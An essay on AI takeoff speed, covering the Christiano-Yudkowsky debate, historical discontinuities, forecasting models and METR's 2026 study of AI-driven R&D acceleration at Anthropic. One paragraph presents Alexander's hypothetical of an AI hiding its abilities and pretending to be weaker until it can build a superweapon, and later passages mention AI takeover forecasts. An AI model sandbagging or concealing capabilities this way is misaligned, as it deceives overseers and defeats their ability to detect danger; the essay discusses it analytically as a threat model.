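If every generation takes three months, five finish within 17 months. If each generation instead takes 20% less time than the last, with a minimum of one month, the first five take 3, 2.4, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2 months, or about 10.1 months in total. The sixth would take slightly less than a month, so the minimum applies from then on, and six more finish before the 17 months are over. That makes 11 generations, more than twice as many. Without a minimum, the generation times would add up to 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15 months, so the number of generations would become infinite two months before the period ended.

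The influence of an earlier system may weaken each time one generation hands over to the next. The number of generations therefore matters as much as the elapsed time to anyone who hopes to affect the last system by working on the first. That number is very sensitive to the minimum time per generation. If the minimum were two weeks instead of one month, 17 generations would finish within the same 17 months.

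## Whether capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps

The equations behind those estimates model AI progress as a continuous curve. But a single discovery might take a system most of the way from human level to superintelligence, leaving no intermediate systems to study. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, while Yudkowsky expects something close to it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

### The case for smooth progress

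Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would be nearly as powerful and so worth a fortune. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months. With many well-funded competitors looking for such opportunities, somebody will take each intermediate step soon after it becomes possible.

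The argument depends on investment arriving early. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected spending to reach trillions by the time it mattered. He accepts that a neglected technology can improve abruptly when a rich developer takes it up, which is roughly how he explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Progress in Go sped up as the work passed from lone programmers to a large team. He guessed that playing strength plotted against spending would look unremarkable, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

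Christiano also considers the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. If AI's contribution to progress grows steadily, it will match the human contribution when AI is about as productive as people are, and total progress will then be about twice as fast as before. He questions the idea that AI would overtake people only once it could double its own capability in ten seconds. He still expects fast acceleration, in which AI might double the pace of the whole field, then double it again after six months and again after another three. A sudden takeoff would be very likely, he thinks, if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started.

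### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that breakthroughs have precursors but denies that the precursors have comparable effects. Physicists at the University of Chicago had an almost-critical nuclear pile an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He sees no reason for technology to translate smoothly into cognitive ability, or for cognitive ability to translate smoothly into effects on the world.

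Christiano claimed that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will precede AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but put the gap at a month or possibly an hour. He argued from the example of a nuclear pile, comparing multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a chain reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size at 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001.

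But a pile changes suddenly because its generations last only a fraction of a second. If each generation took three months, as a round of AI development might, a process with a factor of 1.001 would need 693 generations, or 173 years, to double. The returns to research effort, r, have a similar threshold at 1, and loops just above and just below it progress at nearly the same rate for years. If the first doubling of software quality again takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take about 44 months just above the threshold (λ − β = 0.01) and about 46 months just below it (λ − β = −0.01). Crossing the threshold therefore causes a jump only if returns suddenly rise well above it or the generations are very short.

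In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also finds the comparison hard to apply, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the decay of neutrons. He imagines Elon Musk, immortal and able to edit his own brain, working alone on his own intelligence. Musk would presumably reach superintelligence eventually, but it is unclear whether his second breakthrough would take longer than his first. Likewise, in the growth equation, software improves ever more slowly when r is below 1 but never stops improving, whereas the reaction in a subcritical pile dies out.

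Thresholds outside the AI system are harder to dismiss. An AI that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but it might act as soon as it could conceal everything. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best strategy is to pretend to be weaker for a year. People would see disappointing progress followed by a catastrophe, even though the AI's ability had risen smoothly. The competitors in Christiano's argument could not profit from intermediate abilities they didn't know about. However, the story assumes an AI that already wants to deceive people and does it well.

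### Apes, humans and the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky's case for jumps relies heavily on human evolution. By Alexander's account, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step was unremarkable, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. The second step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. Alexander calls this conversion very forced, and he notes that there were intermediate species such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language and spread over most of the Old World.

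Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour apes for their science or technology. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems, so they would look for such a change and probably find a weak version first. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it opened one, but few companies would make that mistake.

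Yudkowsky grants that developers who aim for general ability should see a somewhat different curve. But natural selection favoured early humans who chipped handaxes and outwitted one another, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear reactors, though it wasn't selected for that. Because selection adds few genes at a time, he infers that a small addition to an ape's brain opened up many fields at once. "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once," he writes. The example is good evidence that such changes are possible, but it gives little reason to expect a competitive industry to come upon one suddenly. Alexander was persuaded not to give the example much weight.

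They also disagree about the "secret sauce", a missing ingredient that would make AI take off but without which it stays limited. Christiano thinks such ingredients are historically uncommon and that AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offers the transformer and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, as counterexamples. AlphaFold 2 combined many ideas that perhaps had precedents elsewhere, but its accuracy shocked the field.

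Christiano also replies that if general reasoning is so valuable, developers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, and the first AI to have it will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but denies that years must pass before the next stage. He argues that an exciting result from a weak system could attract a hundred times as much computing power. The argument seems to me to shift here from insight to resources, because a weak first version gives little warning if its developer can scale it up at once.

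Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's view requires a strange pattern of progress, in which AI helps a little with research, then improves a great deal without helping any more, and then becomes superintelligent. He doubts that the middle stage exists, because interns in some laboratories do much of the work and leave only the hardest problems to the professor.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would separate their views. Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so most observations fit both. Three months later they settled on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky considered only slightly more likely than Christiano did. In another conversation between them, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, as falsifying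 Christiano's view. Two weeks earlier he had counted a different result as slight evidence for that view.

### What older technologies did

Anyone can pick past inventions that support either side, a habit Alexander calls "reference class tennis". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count jumps systematically. The researchers collected likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, chose a measure of progress for each, and compiled its history. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the speed of Atlantic crossings, the power of explosives and the price of books.

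The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that had passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear break from a clear trend.

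The study found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or erratic data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
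| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

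Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found at least one large and robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. This is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

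Jumps were much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Measures closer to the purpose of the activity jumped less. For example, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but Grace found no clear improvement in their cost-effectiveness. This pattern supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother where people care about the result. It offers limited reassurance, though, because energy per kilogram, the measure that jumped, was the one that changed warfare.

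The first transatlantic flight is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about the average speed that the fastest liner reached in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes became faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossings. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record jumped at once to about four times the best liner's speed. An observer who tracked speed and range separately could probably have predicted the jump. AI could follow the same course if its skill at research rose for years while unreliability kept it from working alone.

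Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of competition data. AI Impacts therefore provides a rough base rate for jumps in technology but very little evidence about AI.

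The *Great Eastern* was a 400-year jump when measured against linear or exponential growth in ship size. But British warships had grown along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

### The same progress on different scales

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which Ord describes as the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily. The hypothetical program below gains 100 points a year against an opponent that never improves.

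| Year | Rating compared with opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won, leaving out draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of wins stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. Somebody who checked only whether the program usually won would see one sudden change in year 8. All four descriptions are correct, and Ord sees no agreement on which measure of AI progress is the natural one. If there were a real gap between one program and the next, with nothing in between, it would appear on every continuous scale, though its apparent size would vary.

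Ord's other example compares the time between failures with the percentage of correct answers. Suppose a system fails on 4% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its accuracy climbs steadily from 96% to 100%, while the average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in year four. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that the infinity comes from the choice of measure. A system that never failed at these tasks might still lack other skills, such as creativity. He adds that METR's time horizon, a measure based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, is somewhat similar.

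The same problem came up in a dispute about language models. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a test of how well models predict a standard sample of text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used those scores to predict which abilities would appear, or when. In Alexander's illustration, a score falls by one point every year as the AI improves, and the AI is useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to cite smooth trends when, in his view, the abilities that matter arrive in jumps. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure. The challenge was fair, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody can measure until they exist.

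### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

Recent AI results show both steady growth and a change of pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 that Epoch AI reported in its September 2026 analysis of the index. Growth had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is a change in the growth rate rather than a sudden jump in the score.

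ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when it launched in March. The foundation's later reports give scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). At its recent pace, the Epoch index would have risen only about seven points from March to September.

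The rise looks less abrupt if each score is treated as a chance of success and converted to odds. The odds went from about 1 in 200 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. They grew about 86-fold in four months and then about fourfold in six weeks, which is close to a threefold increase a month in both periods. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, and a score near zero is an unreliable starting point. Still, the numbers are compatible with quick, steady improvement that passed through the middle of the percentage scale, where the same proportional gain in odds adds the most percentage points.

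Benchmarks like this one are also likely to show sudden gains because their designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI fails. There is no earlier trend to extend, so nobody can express the rise in years of previous progress, as AI Impacts did. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's working context. That difference is not a gain over time, and only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

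An average can rise steadily even if every skill in it jumps. An index might average 100 skills, each of which goes from 0 to 100 in a single day. If two skills jump each month, the index rises two points a month and looks smooth over a long period. If one discovery unlocks 40 skills together, the index rises 40 points in a day. A smooth index is therefore some evidence that many skills have not yet jumped at once. Yudkowsky argues from the example of apes that this sometimes happens, and a few years without such a cluster cannot rule one out.

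The average can also hide an important jump. If AI gained the last skill it needs to do research without people in a single day, the index would rise by only one point, even though the feedback loop had just closed. Christiano expects little to change then, because people would already be contributing only modestly. Yudkowsky replies that people did not drop out of playing Go that way. Much depends on how much human work each research result still requires just before full automation. If it requires a few minutes, removing that work changes little, but if researchers still spend weeks checking and redirecting the AI's work, removing that step could speed up research a great deal.

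## How long the interval is expected to last

Writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment is worth running are separate jobs, and AI may take them over at different times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats them as separate stages and forecasts five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replaces the whole coding staff of an AI project |
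| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does all the research on AI software and makes human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

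If the median professional scored 100 on a task and the best person scored 150, an ASI would have to score 250. TED-AI is a demanding version of human-level AI, so the step from TED-AI to ASI is the closest match to the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. However, the group's published odds are for the interval from AC to ASI, which starts earlier, while people still choose the experiments.

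### From a trend line to a date

The first stage starts from a trend in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters guess how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, then extend the trend to find the date when AI reaches that length. They adjust this forecast for several factors. Money, chips and new staff may not keep growing at the present rate, which would slow progress. AI that helps with research would speed it up. Long tasks may also get easier to master once AI has learned to plan and to correct its own mistakes. The model runs many simulations with different settings. Only some of these settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

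The second stage runs from AC to SAR and depends on "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The stage will be short if AI already has good taste by the time it can do all the coding, and long if taste improves slowly or if faster coding helps little because the project lacks the computing power to run more experiments.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and improvements in coding matter less and less. AI's research taste improves, but ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and some simulations get from SAR to ASI within months. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion gradually stops, and the project has to wait for more computing power.

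If the intelligence explosion fizzles before reaching ASI, the wait for enough computing power could be very long. Suppose, for illustration, that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as the project has at that point. The wait would be just under five years if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, but more than 20 years if growth has slowed to 25% a year.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own settings and got a 26% chance of reaching ASI within a year of AC and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his overall view because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and because he thought a project with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. His median for AC to ASI is therefore between one and three years, with a 40% chance that it takes longer or never happens.

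He expected a faster takeoff than his model predicted, but a later arrival. He moved his median arrival date from late 2030 to mid-2032 because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast with Lifland, called it the best existing model of an AI-driven explosion, but he didn't trust it much on arrival dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds. The group's previous model had put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. Most of that change came from better modeling of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding, rather than from new evidence.

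### Simpler models, older models and surveys

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them controls whether each doubling of task length gets easier than the last, and it can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the date too sensitive to a quantity that nobody can pin down. In February 2026 he published a version with eight parameters, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It uses the growth equation from the feedback loop, with computing power as a second input:

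dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where

- S is the efficiency of the software and C is computing power.
- L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated.
- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and to computing power.
- β, as before, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI automates half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it automates 99%, each gets 100 times as much. The share of tasks automated rises along an S-shaped curve as software and computing power improve. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes an efficiency gain of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold, a wide range that reflects how little is known about this step.

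Kwa made several cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates all of the research, and the tasks it has mastered cannot substitute for those it hasn't. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he spent only about 15 hours on the work, used educated guesses for his parameters, and doubts that anyone can test the model on the years before 2025, when AI automated very little research.

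Kwa's figure, like Lifland's 2032, is an arrival date. His model doesn't treat taste as a separate skill, so it cannot represent what happens once AI has better taste than any person. He warns that takeoff could then be faster than the model predicts.

Davidson's 2023 model split hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. For example, if AI needed 10,000 times more effective compute and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years. If AI's own research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take two. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives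 median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so its structure may have held up better than its original date.

Surveys of experts are of limited help in estimating the interval. The AI Futures Project says there is nothing close to a consensus on arrival dates and most experts seem not to have thought much about the question. Even if their dates were reliable, subtracting the median date for human-level AI from the median date for superintelligence would not give the length of the interval. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2060, with superintelligence following in 2029, 2045 or 2061 respectively. The median dates, 2032 and 2045, are 13 years apart, but in two of the three cases the interval lasts one year.

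A survey therefore has to ask what happens after the first milestone. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. It asked them to suppose that AI matches top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that progress becomes more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to represent a field, and they estimated the pace of progress rather than the length of the interval. Still, anyone can compare a threefold speed-up with the pace later observed inside a laboratory.

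### A measuring stick that is too short

METR also supplies the trend that the AI Futures Model starts from. METR gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each one would take a skilled person. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, though METR also reports a stricter version at 80%. The horizon measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the system runs, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

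Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that it can do and others that it can't. METR's set had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, couldn't do. The set included 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that the model solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four of them reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, so if horizons double every four months, the range spans more than a year of progress.

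The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. Harder tasks would extend the scale, but METR would need people to attempt each one or at least estimate how long it takes, and tasks that take weeks are expensive to build. Such tasks also tend to be less like ordinary work, because METR needs them to be self-contained and easy to mark.

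### Two years of progress in one

METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured research at one company instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. The study appeared on 5 November.

The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and the amount of code written. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces much of the public version and says that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases that it considered too sensitive.

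For its central measurement, METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff involved then judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

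That range matters a great deal. If superintelligence lies ten years of progress beyond human-level AI, measured at the old pace, the interval would last 7.7 years at 1.3 times that pace, five years at twice the pace and 3.3 years at three times. If the pace started at twice the old one and doubled every year, the interval would last about two years and two months. The ten-year figure is invented, but the example shows that even an accurate measure of today's pace would not show whether the pace is rising, which is the more important question.

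METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident about this, because their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. People still direct the work, and AI mostly assists them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence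 because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress.

In Kwa's model, productivity can rise much more than the pace of software progress. If the return to labour, α, is 0.2, which is near the middle of his range, doubling everyone's productivity speeds up software progress by only 15%. Doubling the pace would require a 32-fold gain in productivity. At the top of his range, where α is 0.35, it would require about a sevenfold gain. Progress depends heavily on computing power, and extra labour runs into diminishing returns, which helps explain why METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising.

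Kwa (2026) estimated that AI had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as before, and under that assumption every standard economic model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and the estimate would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job.

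### What the public can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on that evidence. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

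Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The roadmap argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost any measurement of takeoff speed, and it gets stronger as takeoff gets faster.

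In an earlier case, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's critique of the affair, compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was true of that figure, but readers would hardly have guessed how close it was to two.

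In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The forecasts move

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within weeks. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that the study was the biggest single reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario their group published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress this fast at about 4%.

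All the group's forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If SAR comes first, as in their model, TED-AI before 2028 would put both milestones within the roughly 14 months between the update and the end of 2027. Their forecast therefore implies at least a 35% to 65% chance that the gap between the two is at most about 14 months, and it would usually be shorter. These odds apply only to the step up to AI that matches top experts, not to the step from there to ASI.

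It is unclear how much weight the revision deserves. A forecaster who gave an event a 4% chance should revise his views when it happens. But in December 2025 the group made its date for full coding automation about four years later, and within the following year it made its date for SAR about three years earlier. Those are different milestones, but both dates depend on how much AI speeds up research, and the group keeps revising that estimate. The largest piece of new evidence comes from one company, and most of it is secret. Mowshowitz, who expects a fast takeoff, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

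### Reasons to expect a longer interval

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He draws on data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. In these data, the work is messier and the tasks AI can complete are much shorter than the benchmark charts suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task at which OpenAI's systems succeeded 80% of the time on real internal work grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted. Naam finds that the gap is growing. A constant lag of a year would delay the start of the interval by a year without changing its length, but a growing gap suggests that the interval would also last longer.

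Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same kind of detail, so he and METR are mostly describing different firms. They are also describing different work, since METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to vaguer ones. Both could therefore be right. Evidence from real assignments has a further problem, because people give harder work to better systems, and success can then grow slowly even if ability grows quickly. But Naam's evidence bears on research taste, which includes knowing which messy question to pursue. No one can mark that skill automatically, and it decides how long the stage from AC to SAR will last.

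METR's baseline is another weak point. Epoch AI tested several curves against data from 2023 onward and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast. On this account, progress sped up because developers found a new method, which doesn't require a feedback loop. METR's comparison period includes time before and after these models arrived, so it probably mixes slower and faster progress. METR itself also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low, which would make any later rate look like an acceleration.

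The rise is also harder to see from outside. Epoch's index of the best models from all companies has stayed close to its trend since late 2024, while Anthropic's index shows a doubling for Anthropic. Benjamin Todd examined an earlier disagreement between the two indices in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and autonomous tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, since coding and autonomy matter more for starting a feedback loop. Unreleased models also account for some of the difference. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos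 and no lasting change of pace.

Computing power is the most obvious alternative to the feedback loop as an explanation of AI progress. Developers have been buying far more chips every year, and in Kwa's model this accounts for much of the progress. With α at 0.2 and computing power held fixed, going from no automation to 99% makes software progress only about 2.5 times as fast. But steady growth in computing power can't explain a doubling of the pace. That growth would have had to speed up, and METR is confident that growth in training compute did not. The objection still applies to future progress. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. If computing power drives most of the progress, an interval that begins in 2027 would benefit from rapid growth, while one that begins in 2035 would have to rely much more on the feedback loop.

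Even if AI did cause an acceleration, that acceleration might not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues observed a productivity gain of 9% per index point, and a self-sustaining loop needs 15%, so the loop has a strength of roughly 0.6 (9 divided by 15). An improvement from outside the loop, such as a better chip, would then lead to further improvements 0.6 times the size of the first, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total would be 2.5 times its size. A steady supply of new chips and staff would likewise produce progress up to 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. METR's twofold acceleration is below that limit, so it is compatible with a loop that amplifies human effort without sustaining itself. But the gain per point has been growing, so a loop with a strength of 0.6 this year might later pass 1, the threshold for sustaining itself.

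In three days of talks in November 2026 and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, by Mowshowitz's account. A takeover is a different endpoint from ASI, so his estimate cannot be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's. The change is still striking for someone who became associated with "slow takeoff" and once put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. He need not have changed his mind about whether progress would come in jumps, since he had long expected AI to double the pace of research and then double it again in less time.

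## What it means to shape a later AI system

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that AI able to replace human labour would reduce society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter, who also wrote the essay *A path to human autonomy*, expected a period before superintelligence that might be short but have large effects. During it, several human-level AI systems would interact with people, and together they would shape the superintelligence that followed. The commenter reasoned that early human-level AI will probably be as uneven as today's AI, which is very good at some things and poor at others.

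Another commenter, quila, accepted this provided that "shaping" meant only having a causal effect, not necessarily the one anyone hoped for. The essayist confirmed this meaning and compared self-improving AI to a boulder rolling downhill, and humanity to a stone in its path that may change the boulder's course but will probably not survive the collision.

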